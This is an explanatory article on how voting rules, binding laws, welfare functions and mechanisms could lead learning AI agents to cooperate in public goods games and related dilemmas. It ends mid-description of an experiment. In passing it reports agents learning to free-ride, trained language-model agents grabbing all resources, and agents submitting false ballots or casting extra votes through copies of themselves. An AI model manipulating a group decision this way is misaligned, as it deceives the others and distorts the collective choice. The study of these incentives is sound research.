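# Voting and Preference Aggregation as Ways to Make Learning AI Agents Cooperate

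## Social dilemmas, learning agents and voting rules

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if everyone does so. Overfishing is a standard example, because each boat profits from a larger catch but together the boats destroy the stock they depend on. AI agents can face the same problem when several share an environment and each learns to raise its own reward. A small branch of research looks for a remedy in social choice theory, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as the study of how to aggregate agents' preferences in support of a collective choice. Voting is its most familiar tool. Another is the welfare function, a formula that combines the agents' individual payoffs into one score for the group. Whether either tool can lead learning agents to cooperate depends on the game, how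 the agents learn, and what the group's decision controls.

### A public goods game with five agents

The public goods game is the usual model of a social dilemma with more than two players. In an example with five agents, each starts with one unit and decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. The environment doubles the pot and splits it equally among all five, regardless of who contributed.

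If all five agents contribute, the pot grows from 5 to 10 and each agent receives 2. If none contribute, each keeps its 1 unit. If four contribute and one keeps its unit, the pot grows from 4 to 8 and all five receive 1.6, which leaves the free-rider with 2.6 in total.

Writing aᵢ for agent i's contribution, the payoff is

payoffᵢ = 1 − aᵢ + (2/5) × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅)

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version, in which the pot grows by a factor r and n players share it. Whenever r/n is below 1, contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives an agent the highest payoff whatever the others do. Here r/n is 0.4, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to each of the five agents, including the contributor. The group receives 2 for every 1 contributed, but the contributor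 loses 0.6.

| Other agents that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) defines a Nash equilibrium as a choice of strategy by each player such that no player can benefit by changing its own strategy alone. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because any agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 2.6 by keeping its unit. A group with four contributors is not in equilibrium either, since each contributor can move from 1.6 to 2.2 in the same way. When nobody contributes, an agent that starts contributing alone drops from 1 to 0.4, so no agent benefits from changing. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, but all five agents would prefer the one in which everyone contributes.

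*Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) uses a wider definition of social dilemmas that includes milder ones such as the Stag Hunt. In this two-player game, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but fear that the partner will not hunt stag keeps players from the better one. A believable announcement could be enough to solve the Stag Hunt, but not the public goods game, where an agent that is certain of four contributors still does better by keeping its unit.

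When a game is repeated, agents can also reward and punish each other for earlier rounds. Fatima and colleagues note that repeated play has many equilibria and that classical game theory does not determine which one the players will reach. If the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma (the two-player relative of the public goods game) know everything about the game, including when it ends, theory still predicts defection in every round. Repetition also matters for a common-pool resource, a shared stock such as a fishery that regrows if the agents harvest with restraint and collapses if they do not.

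### How a reinforcement learner comes to free-ride

A reinforcement learner starts out knowing none of this arithmetic. It changes its behaviour by trial and error to raise its own cumulative reward. In Q-learning, the textbook method, the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s it can find itself in and each action a it can take there. The number is its running estimate of the total reward that will follow. After every round the agent corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

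Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate the newest experience replaces. The last term is the highest entry for the new state s′, and the discount factor γ sets how much this estimate of future reward counts. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally picks one at random so that it doesn't settle too early on an action that merely started well.

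Five such learners play the public goods game with α at 0.1, no weight on the future, and every table entry starting at zero. At first they act at random, so on average two of the other four contribute, and an agent earns 1.2 by contributing and 1.8 by keeping. One typical trial of each action raises the two entries to 0.12 and 0.18, and further trials move them towards 1.2 and 1.8. The agent starts to keep its unit in most rounds. The other four do the same for the same reason, and everyone's earnings fall towards 1. The advantage of keeping stays at 0.6 as earnings fall. Giving weight to future rewards does not help by itself if the agent does not distinguish one state from another, because the future term then adds the same amount to both entries.

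Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that Q-learning provably converges to the best policy when a single agent learns in a fixed environment, under suitable conditions on the learning rate. This guarantee no longer holds with several learners, because each agent's environment includes the others and changes whenever one of them improves its policy. Du and colleagues describe this problem as non-stationarity.

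For example, suppose an agent in the five-agent game has learned that keeping earns 1.8 and contributing earns 1.2. The others then stop contributing, and its estimate for keeping falls towards 1.0. It has hardly tried contributing since, so its estimate for contributing is still near 1.2, and contributing now looks better. The agent goes back to contributing, earns 0.4, and lowers that estimate too. If the other four had happened to go back in the same round, it would have earned 2 and raised the estimate instead.

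Learning agents tend to drift towards free-riding, but there are known exceptions. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, according to the review by Zheng and colleagues, Q-learners can reach high levels of cooperation if they retain much of their past experience and weigh the future heavily. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, looked for the same effect among 10,000 Q-learners on a grid. Each agent played five-player public goods games with its four nearest neighbours and could observe whether most of them were contributors or free-riders. An agent surrounded by free-riders sometimes learned to contribute, because its far-sighted estimate included the low payoffs in a neighbourhood without contributors. But contributions took hold only when the multiplier exceeded about 3.29, well above the multiplier of 2 in a game where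 the pot doubles, and they failed to appear when the learners were forgetful or short-sighted. The threshold applies only roughly to a closed group of five, since each agent on the grid belongs to several overlapping groups.

Fatima and colleagues conclude from their literature survey that reinforcement learning alone may not resolve a social dilemma, so researchers usually add a mechanism that rewards cooperation. A vote could be one such mechanism.

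### In what sense a language-model agent learns

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives a prompt and acts in an environment. It reads a description of the game, a record of earlier rounds and perhaps messages from the other agents, then writes its move. Its weights, the numerical parameters set by training, normally do not change while it plays. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as the usual arrangement, with adaptation happening mainly through changes to the prompt.

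Some versions are more elaborate. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) compares an agent that retrieves stored memories, one that rewrites a strategy section in its own prompt, and one that edits its prompt, its memory, its skill files and the code that controls it. All three keep the model's weights frozen, in large part because retraining a large model after every session is prohibitively expensive. Training on a handful of recent interactions also tends to erode the model's general abilities. However, *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) points out that weight updates can absorb strategies that a short memory entry cannot reliably capture.

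Such an agent therefore learns in a weaker sense than a Q-learner does. When a Q-learner receives a reward of 2.6 for free-riding, the update rule raises the entry for free-riding, and enough repetitions will change what the agent does. A language-model agent has no such rule. With the same 2.6 in its record, it may free-ride again, or it may keep contributing because its training has disposed it to be fair. Its behavior therefore depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt, and it cannot safely be assumed to cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games.

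Training a language model's weights on its own payoffs removes the distinction between language-model agents and reinforcement learning agents. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of independent reinforcement learning to models from several families in three two-player dilemmas. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but fell to that payoff as training went on. In a bargaining game where each agent privately learned how much it valued a set of coins, the trained agents reported their valuations honestly but still proposed to take all the coins.

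How much an experiment can prove depends on the kind of agent it uses. A simulation with reinforcement learners tests whether cooperation lasts when agents keep searching for actions that earn more reward. An experiment with prompted language models tests how the models' existing dispositions respond to a vote, usually over far fewer rounds, and a good result may not last under training.

### Voting rules

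A voting rule is a procedure that turns the agents' ballots into one collective choice. The rules that matter most here ask for different things on the ballot:

- Under plurality, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins.
- Majority rule uses the same ballot but demands more than half the votes, so it can end without a winner. With two options and no ties, it agrees with plurality.
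- Under approval voting, each voter marks every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins.
- The Borda count asks for a full ranking. With n options, a voter's first choice gets n − 1 points, its second n − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last.
- Median voting applies where the options lie on a scale, such as a tax rate. Each voter names its preferred point and the middle one wins.

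The rules can choose different options from the same rankings. Suppose the five agents must set one contribution level for everybody and that, unlike in the basic game, each further fraction of a unit costs more to give than the last, with the cost rising faster for some agents than for others. They rank four options as follows.

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | half | quarter | none |
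| 2 | full | half | quarter | none |
| 3 | half | quarter | full | none |
| 4 | quarter | half | none | full |
| 5 | none | quarter | half | full |

Plurality selects a full contribution, which gets two votes while each other option gets one. Majority rule has no winner, because no option has three of the five first-choice votes. The Borda count selects half a unit, with 10 points against 9 for a quarter, 7 for full and 4 for none. If each agent approves its top two options, half wins again with four approvals. The median rule also selects half, the middle of the first choices (none, quarter, half, full, full). Half a unit beats every other option in a head-to-head vote, so it is the Condorcet winner.

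Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which plurality elects A, the Borda count elects B, and C wins every head-to-head contest. Thirteen of the 21 voters rank A last. Arrow's theorem, as Dafoe and colleagues summarise it, states that in general no voting rule can satisfy a certain set of reasonable properties without making one voter a dictator.

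In the basic public goods game, though, the choice of rule hardly matters. All five agents rank "everyone contributes", worth 2, above "nobody contributes", worth 1, so any of these rules will select it if they vote for what they prefer. Cooperation is difficult because each agent can do better by leaving the others to contribute, so the important question is how much the result of the vote controls what they do next.

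### Three ways in which aggregation could bring about cooperation

The most direct way to use voting is to let it fix the agents' actions. The five agents choose between "everyone contributes" and "nobody contributes", and the environment applies the result to all five units. An agent whose vote decides the outcome compares a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1, because it can no longer earn 2.6 by keeping its unit while the others contribute. This depends on the vote being binding, which means that the environment imposes the result on dissenters too. If the vote is only advisory, each agent can ignore it and the option of earning 2.6 returns.

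A group can also vote on a leader, a law or a mechanism, and let the agents choose their own actions under it. Suppose the five adopt a law that takes 0.7 from any agent that keeps its unit. Free-riding on four contributors then yields 1.9, while contributing yields 2. If nobody else contributes, keeping the unit yields 0.3 and contributing yields 0.4. Contributing is now the dominant strategy, because the fine exceeds the 0.6 that an agent saves by keeping its unit. With a fine of 0.5, free-riding would still yield more. For this approach to work, the vote must therefore select a good law, and the law must change which action yields more.

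An elected leader without the power to fine depends on the others' willingness to follow. A mediator, a third party that agents may let move for them, can work without fines. Suppose it publishes a plan to contribute for everyone if all five agents delegate, and otherwise to contribute nothing. An agent that expects the other four to delegate earns 2 by joining them and 1 by staying out. Dafoe and colleagues make the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player's credible promise to cooperate if and only if the other does is enough to remove the dilemma.

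In the remaining use of aggregation, which needs no ballots, a designer uses a welfare function to combine the agents' payoffs into a score, then trains the agents to maximize that score or pays them according to it. In the five-agent game, the sum of payoffs is 5 plus the number of contributors. If each Q-learner receives that sum as its reward, a contribution always raises the reward by 1, and the update rule that produced free-riders will tend to produce contributors. Alternatively, a planner (a central program that sets payments, taxes or rules for the other agents) can leave the agents' own rewards in place and pay them more than 0.6 for each contribution.

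Training on a group score makes learning harder because agents cannot tell from a single shared reward whose action produced it, which Du and colleagues describe as the credit-assignment problem. Selfish agents can also exploit agents trained this way. When Piche and colleagues trained language models on the sum of both players' rewards in the coin game, two such agents earned 49.9 each per round, against 27.5 each for two selfishly trained agents. Paired with a selfish agent, the cooperative one earned 17.5 and its partner 50.6. Training on a group score therefore works best for a designer who controls every agent in the game. Voting on actions or laws instead requires control over the environment, and can in principle work without changing how the agents are trained.

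### Voting for a more accurate answer

Much of the current work on voting among language models aims to improve accuracy rather than cooperation. Developers put the same question to several agents and take the majority answer, hoping that individual errors cancel out. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting accounts for most of the gains that others had credited to debate between agents. With one small open model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 72% for a single agent, 74% after one form of two-round debate and 77% under a plain majority vote. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) likewise found that debate among three agents improved only slightly on the majority of their first answers.

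Majority voting can choose the wrong answer when several models make the same mistake. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different vendors debated 1,754 questions and split two to one on 686 of them. In 175 of those splits, about a quarter, the outvoted model was right.

These results have little bearing on social dilemmas. The agents in these studies share a goal, the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the votes, and no agent profits when the group gets it wrong. Voting helps there to the extent that it filters out mistakes. But free-riding in the public goods game is not a mistake from the free-rider's point of view. If five agents correctly work out which move earns them the most, each will conclude that it is keeping the unit, and polling them on that question would only confirm it.

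## When a vote makes cooperation the rational choice

Suppose the five agents vote on a single contribution, c, that the environment then takes from all of them. Each agent keeps 1 − c of its unit. The pot of 5c doubles to 10c, and an equal share of it is 2c, so the payoff is

1 − c + 2c = 1 + c

Every agent earns the most at c = 1, so all five prefer full contribution, although none would contribute if choosing alone.

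### Binding and advisory votes

Suppose the ballot offers full contribution or none, and full contribution passes if at least three agents vote yes. An agent's payoff then depends on the other four votes as follows.

| Yes votes among the other four | Payoff from voting yes | Payoff from voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 2 |

Voting yes never earns an agent less than voting no, and it earns more when the others split two to two. This makes voting yes a weakly dominant strategy. In a two-to-two split, the agent is a pivotal voter, meaning its vote decides the result.

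With n agents and a pot that grows by a factor r, the same steps give a payoff of 1 + (r − 1)c, which rises with c whenever r is above 1. A binding vote on a uniform contribution therefore works wherever the dilemma exists. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) shows that the temptation to free-ride grows with the number of players. With a doubled pot, each unit an agent contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.6 in a group of five and by 0.92 in a group of 25. If everyone contributes fully, each agent's payoff still rises by 1 in both groups.

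An advisory vote doesn't change the game's payoffs, so free-riding remains the dominant strategy whatever the result. Agents that foresee this have no reason to vote one way rather than the other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where non-binding promises cannot produce cooperation. This argument assumes that agents care only about their own payoffs. A language-model agent might follow an advisory vote because its training has inclined it to keep agreements.

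### What enforcement and uniformity contribute

Voting is only part of what produces this result. If the environment imposed a uniform contribution and let one randomly chosen agent set the level, that agent would also choose 1. Enforcement removes the option of earning 2.6, and uniformity makes each agent contribute the same amount it chooses for the others. The vote then sets that amount. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (2012) adopts Elinor Ostrom's definition of an institution, which lists aggregation rules separately from rules about which actions are allowed and what payoffs follow from them.

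Requiring the same contribution from everyone matters most when the public good is not very productive. Suppose the pot grows by half instead of doubling, so each unit contributed returns 0.3 to each of the five agents. Full contribution gives each agent 1.5. If agents can vote on who must contribute, three can exempt themselves and require the other two to contribute. The three then get 1.6 each, while the two contributors get 0.6 each, less than the 1 they would have had without a vote. The group's total falls from 7.5 to 6. With a doubled pot, the same plan would give the majority only 1.8 each, so they would prefer full contribution, which gives them 2 each.

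Buchanan and Tullock describe a larger case in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A hundred farmers share the cost of repairing local roads, and four or five of them depend on each road. If they vote on each repair separately, every repair loses by a wide margin. If they trade votes, each farmer makes deals with just enough others to get a majority, and considers only the cost of the roads in those deals. Other majorities approve repairs to other roads, everyone's taxes pay for all the repairs, and the township spends more on roads than its farmers would want. If the farmers instead voted on every repair as though it were for their own road, the median preference would set one standard for the whole township. But each farmer does better by supporting repairs to their own road and opposing the rest.

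### Unequal costs and the median voter

The derivation also assumed that every agent loses the same amount by contributing. Suppose instead that a binding rule takes one unit from each agent and returns 2 to each, but some agents lose more than others by giving up the unit. An agent votes yes if its loss is below 2.

| Costs of the five agents | Effect on agents 1 to 3 | Effect on agents 4 and 5 | Majority vote | Change in total welfare |
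|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 5, 5 | +0.5 each | −3 each | passes, 3 to 2 | −4.5 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 each | +1.5 each | fails, 2 to 3 | +1.5 |

In the first case, a majority passes a rule that makes the group worse off, and in the second it rejects one that would make the group better off. A yes-or-no vote records whether an agent gains but not how much. Buchanan and Tullock regard this as a serious defect of simple majority voting.

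The group gains if the average cost is below 2, but the vote passes if the median cost is below 2. In the first case the median is 1.5 and the average is 2.9, so the vote passes and the group loses. In the second the median is 2.5 and the average is 1.7, so the vote fails even though the group would have gained. Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, worked out when the two criteria agree. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (Bergstrom, 1979) restates his result that majority voting is efficient if voters pay equal shares of the tax and their valuations of one more unit are symmetrically distributed. For less balanced groups, Bergstrom proposes varying the tax rates with income and other observable characteristics.

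Compensation can have a similar effect. In the second case, agents 4 and 5 could pay 0.9 each, which would give the other three 0.6 each. The rule would then leave agents 1 to 3 better off by 0.1 each and agents 4 and 5 by 0.6 each, so all five would vote for it.

Another remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which agents report how much each option is worth to them instead of casting votes. The group takes the option with the highest total, and payments remove any gain from misreporting. With honest reports, the mechanism would reject the first rule and accept the second. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) compares VCG with median voting and a randomly chosen dictator, in a model of countries whose citizens vote on their country's move in a game. Although VCG voting is unrealistic, the paper uses it as a baseline because it allows an exact solution, whereas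 median voting has to be approximated by repeatedly computing best responses. Even an ideal vote within each country would not resolve any dilemma between the countries.

When the ballot offers several levels of contribution, the median voter theorem identifies the one that a majority will accept. Vlek's lecture slides *Duncan Black* give the original 1948 version, which states that a committee adopts the median motion if all voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite level and likes other levels less the farther they are from it in either direction.

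To see why this holds for five agents, let m be the third-highest of their favourite levels. Level m gets at least three votes against any higher level, from the agents whose favourite is m or lower. It also gets at least three votes against any lower level, from the agents whose favourite is m or higher. So no other level can win a majority against m.

One agent whose preferences are not single-peaked can break the result. Suppose two agents rank full contribution first, half second and none third, while two others rank half first, none second and full third. The fifth agent considers a half-finished project a waste, so it ranks none first, full second and half last. Full beats half by 3 to 2, half beats none by 4 to 1, and none beats full by 3 to 2. If the group votes on two levels and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes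 controls the outcome.

The theorem also requires the options to lie on a single scale. If a group votes on a contribution level and the size of a fine together, every option may lose to some other option in a majority vote. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which the average voter's favourite is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64% of the votes.

### When no ballot changes the result

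Even with equal costs, the binding vote has a bad equilibrium in which all five agents vote no. An agent that switches to yes only changes the count from 0–5 to 1–4 and still earns 1, so no agent can benefit from changing its vote alone. An agent that understands the game can still see that voting yes never lowers its reward and raises it if exactly two others vote yes. A reinforcement learner has to discover this from its rewards, which its vote affects only in rounds when it decides the outcome.

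On average, voting yes therefore earns more than voting no by

chance of being pivotal × gain if the rule passes

With a doubled pot, the gain is 1. Under majority rule, an agent in a group of five is pivotal when exactly two of the other four vote yes. If each of them does so independently with probability q, the chance that the agent is pivotal is 6 × q² × (1 − q)². In a group of 25, exactly 12 of the other 24 must vote yes for an agent to be pivotal. If the rule requires unanimity, an agent is pivotal only when everyone else votes yes.

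| Probability that each other agent votes yes | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Unanimity of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.161 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 | 0.265 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.0000008 | 0.0001 |

Five learners that start by voting at random receive a clear signal in favour of yes, but the signal is much weaker if they start out voting no. When the others vote yes with probability 0.1, a Q-learner in a group of five earns 1.052 on average by voting yes and 1.004 by voting no. With a learning rate of 0.1, chance alone typically moves its estimate for yes by about 0.05, which is about as large as the difference between the two averages. In a group of 25, at the same probability, its vote would decide the outcome about once in 1.3 million rounds. Without a vote, keeping the unit earns 0.6 more in every round.

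Rewards from successful votes add to the confusion, because an agent that voted no also earns 2 when the rule passes, and its learning update then raises the entry for voting no.

Zhu and colleagues designed a learning method for a closely related game. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees everyone's proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds only if all agents commit, so the decision works like a unanimous vote. Otherwise, they all act freely. The update rule for the commitment decision includes a term based on the plan's advantage over free choice. This term is zero unless all the others commit, which is when the agent's own decision determines whether the plan binds.

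In Zhu and colleagues' method, each agent works out how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit, using either their actual policies or its own estimates of them. In one version, training also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than free choice would. They added the penalty because mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the commitment game, and learners can fail to find the better equilibrium.

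In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned to cooperate, while independently trained agents learned to defect. With the penalty, groups of two, three, five and ten also played a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. They agreed on a plan more than 99% of the time, but did not always contribute fully. Each contribution adds 0.5 to the group's total, so a group of five would gain 2.5 if everyone contributed. The group of five gained 1.99, almost exactly what four contributors and one free-rider would produce. The group of ten gained 3.66 out of a possible 5.

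The likely reason is that each agent proposes only its own action. One of the five can offer to contribute nothing, and the other four still do better by accepting, since each gets back 1.2 for the unit it contributes. If the agents voted on a single contribution level for everyone, no agent could make such an offer.

### Schemes that bind only those who join

A majority vote also binds the agents that voted against it. An opt-in scheme binds only those that accept it, which gives each agent a reason to stay outside. Suppose the pot is doubled and a pact to contribute takes effect once three agents have signed. With exactly three signatories, each earns 1.2 and each outsider earns 2.2. No signatory gains by leaving, because the pact would lapse and everyone would earn 1. Neither outsider gains by joining, because a fourth signatory would earn only 1.6. The pact is stable, but the group earns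 a total of 8 instead of the 10 it would earn if everyone contributed.

If the pact requires all five signatures, no agent gains by staying outside, and all five can sign and earn 2, but a single refusal blocks the agreement. A binding majority vote avoids both problems, since two dissenters can neither opt out of the rule nor block it.

Opt-in schemes also differ in the promises they require. Conditional promises can resolve a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Zhu and colleagues point out that an unconditional promise by one player cannot. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, cites a related result by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that the dilemma also persists if each player can commit to side payments on its own.

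*Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) constructs a contract for a Prisoner's Dilemma with any number of players and proves that signing it is a dominant strategy. Joint cooperation then becomes a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can all gain by deviating together. The paper extends the approach to public goods that require a minimum total contribution.

Such thresholds can make agents pivotal without any ballot, because one missing contribution may make the project fail. In *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, Chen, Tao and Yu (2021) proved that when agents have unequal endowments, deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which the project succeeds is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large group. An outside sponsor can create such an equilibrium by investing in the project directly or by matching the agents' contributions,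 and matching can always be cheaper.

### Who pays for enforcement

Binding dissenters requires someone to monitor and punish them. Suppose the five agents adopt a fine of 0.7 for free-riding and fund a monitor with a levy of 0.2 per agent per round. If everyone contributes and pays the levy, each earns 1.8. An agent that contributes but withholds the levy earns 2, as long as the monitor keeps running. If all five withhold it, there is no monitor and no fine, and free-riding is dominant again. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (2017) calls this the second-order free-rider problem, because punishing free-riders is itself a collective good. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that enforcing social norms often runs into the same problem.

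The group could also fine agents that withhold the levy. This seems to start a regress, because someone must then punish those who fail to punish the evaders. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues argue in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (2014) that a central authority can stop it. Once the group has paid for an authority to punish free-riders, it costs relatively little to have it punish evaders as well. The same institution handles both offences, so no third level of punishment is necessary.

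The group still has to choose such an authority, and Hilbe and colleagues tested whether people would. They had 25 groups of five students play a public goods game under both kinds of authority. When the authority also punished tax evaders, cooperation rose from 61% to 96.5%, and average earnings rose from 0.63 to 0.86 euros per round. Fifteen groups then chose between the two by a majority vote that bound everyone for the remaining 15 rounds, and 12 of them chose the stricter authority. In the other ten groups, each student could choose an authority each round. At first, only two of these groups had at least half their members under the stricter one. Average earnings over this part of the experiment were 0.86 euros with the binding vote and 0.64 without it.

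Hilbe and colleagues suggest that students were more willing to accept a constraint when it also applied to the others. However, the vote also fixed the choice for 15 rounds, which may have encouraged long-term thinking, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

Other proposals do without a compulsory levy. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* (2015) models agents that reward or punish others for their contributions and automatically do the same for their willingness to reward or punish. This sustains cooperation without a fund that agents must pay into before they know whether anyone will free-ride. But the model assumes this automatic link, and cooperation would break down again if agents could leave the second kind of reward and punishment to others. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in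 a public goods game*, tested a system in which one leader punishes group members with money that members choose to give. Members can still leave the funding to others.

Software offers a simpler solution when one operator controls the environment. In the game Zhu and colleagues designed, the environment carries out an agreed plan, so the agents have no levy to pay or withhold. The operator pays to build and run the system. This works only if the operator controls every action that matters. If agents can hide part of a harvest or act outside the environment, they can free-ride again and need another way to make their commitments credible. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as candidates.

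## Strategic voting, copied agents and who gets a vote

An enforced vote stops agents from free-riding on the result, but it also gives them a reason to influence it. An agent can submit a ranking that differs from its true one, and a software agent may be able to cast extra ballots through copies of itself. A reinforcement learner can submit a false ranking without intending to deceive, because its update rule raises the estimated value of whichever ballot has earned more reward, whether or not that ballot matches its preferences.

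### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known limit on voting rules in 1951. His theorem concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into one ranking for the whole group. It assumes at least three options and at least two voters (but a finite number), and it requires the rule to return a consistent ranking whatever rankings the voters submit. Arrow added two conditions:

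- Unanimity: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y, and not on where the voters place other options.

Only dictatorships meet both conditions. In a dictatorship, the group ranks x above y whenever one particular voter does.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that pick a single winner. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) state it in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*. When there are three or more alternatives and voters can have any preferences, no deterministic rule is strategy-proof, onto and nondictatorial at once. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. It is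 onto if every option wins under some set of ballots, and dictatorial if the same voter's favourite always wins.

The five agents' Borda count over contribution levels illustrates both theorems. With honest ballots, half a unit wins with 10 points and a quarter comes second with 9. Agent 4's true ranking is quarter, half, none, full, but it could report quarter, none, full, half instead.

| Option | Honest ballots | Agent 4 misreports | Agents 3 and 4 misreport |
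|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Half | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Quarter | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| None | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Agent 4's false ballot takes two points from half, so its favourite wins. No agent has changed its order of half and quarter, since agent 4 puts quarter above half on both its true and false ballots, but the group's order of the two has flipped. The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and agent 4 benefits from that violation.

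In the last column, agent 3 tries the same trick to defend half. Its true ranking is half, quarter, full, none, but it reports half, full, none, quarter. Full contribution now wins, although agents 3, 4 and 5 would all prefer either half or a quarter. In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) see the possibility of a wrong outcome like this as the basic problem with strategic reports.

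### When honest voting is safe

Wagman and Conitzer list three settings in which the theorem does not apply. One is a choice between two options, where majority rule is strategy-proof because voting for the option an agent likes less can only help that option win. Splitting a larger choice into a series of yes-or-no votes does not avoid the theorem, because the series as a whole is still a rule with three or more possible results.

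If preferences are single-peaked, the median rule is strategy-proof. In the five agents' election, it selects half a unit. Agent 4 prefers a quarter, but if it names zero instead, the median is still half. It can change the median only by naming a level above half, which moves the result further from a quarter.

Payments make honest reporting safe even when there are many options in no particular order. Groves mechanisms are the family to which the VCG mechanism belongs, and all of them adopt the option with the highest reported total value. If the group adopts option x, agent i ends up with

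its own value for x + the others' reported values for x − a charge that depends only on the others' reports

Agent i cannot influence the charge, so it does best when the group picks the option that maximises the sum of the first two terms. The mechanism picks that option if agent i reports honestly. The VCG mechanism is the version in which the charge equals the highest total that the others could have reached without agent i. An agent then pays only if its report changes the result, and it pays the amount the others lose from that change.

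In the earlier example, three agents gain 0.5 each from a rule and the other two lose 3 each, for a total of −4.5. If agent 1 claims a gain of 5.1 instead of 0.5, the reported total rises to 0.1 and the rule passes. But the other four lose 5 in total, so agent 1 must pay 5 for a rule that is worth 0.5 to it. A drawback of Groves mechanisms is that payments do not generally sum to zero. Money may have to leave the group, and returning it can give the agents a reason to misreport again.

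Voting rules can also use lotteries. Conitzer and Yokoo cite a 1977 result by Gibbard that allows, for example, holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn options or choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn agent. Voters have no reason to lie under either procedure. However, choosing a random agent's favourite in the five-agent election would impose full contribution two times in five, even though a majority prefers half contribution to full.

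The basic public goods game does not need these methods, because a binding vote on full contribution or none has only two options. If the agents vote on a uniform level and the cost of contributing rises at different rates for different agents, preferences are normally single-peaked and the median rule works. Payments are also feasible in a simulation, where the operator can raise or lower any agent's reward, but the operator could then skip the vote and pay the agents to contribute.

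The protection disappears when the group must choose among several leaders, or among laws that differ in more than one respect. Most common-pool problems involve such a choice, such as how to divide a fishery's total catch into individual quotas. Each agent prefers the division that gives it the most, so the options do not lie on a common scale. The fishery would survive under any of these divisions, so strategic voting affects only who gets the fish. It threatens cooperation itself if false ballots lead the group to a bad law, as they led the five agents to a level that three of them disliked.

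### What learners do to elections

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that a profitable false ballot exists in some election. Such elections could be rare, or the false ballot could be too hard to find. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) tested this by training more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. In each election, one network cast a ballot and all the other voters were honest. The network received its own utilities and partial information about the other ballots, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head contest, then chose among all possible rankings (720 with six candidates). Holliday and colleagues measured the network's gain over an honest ballot as a share of the utility gap between its best and worst candidates.

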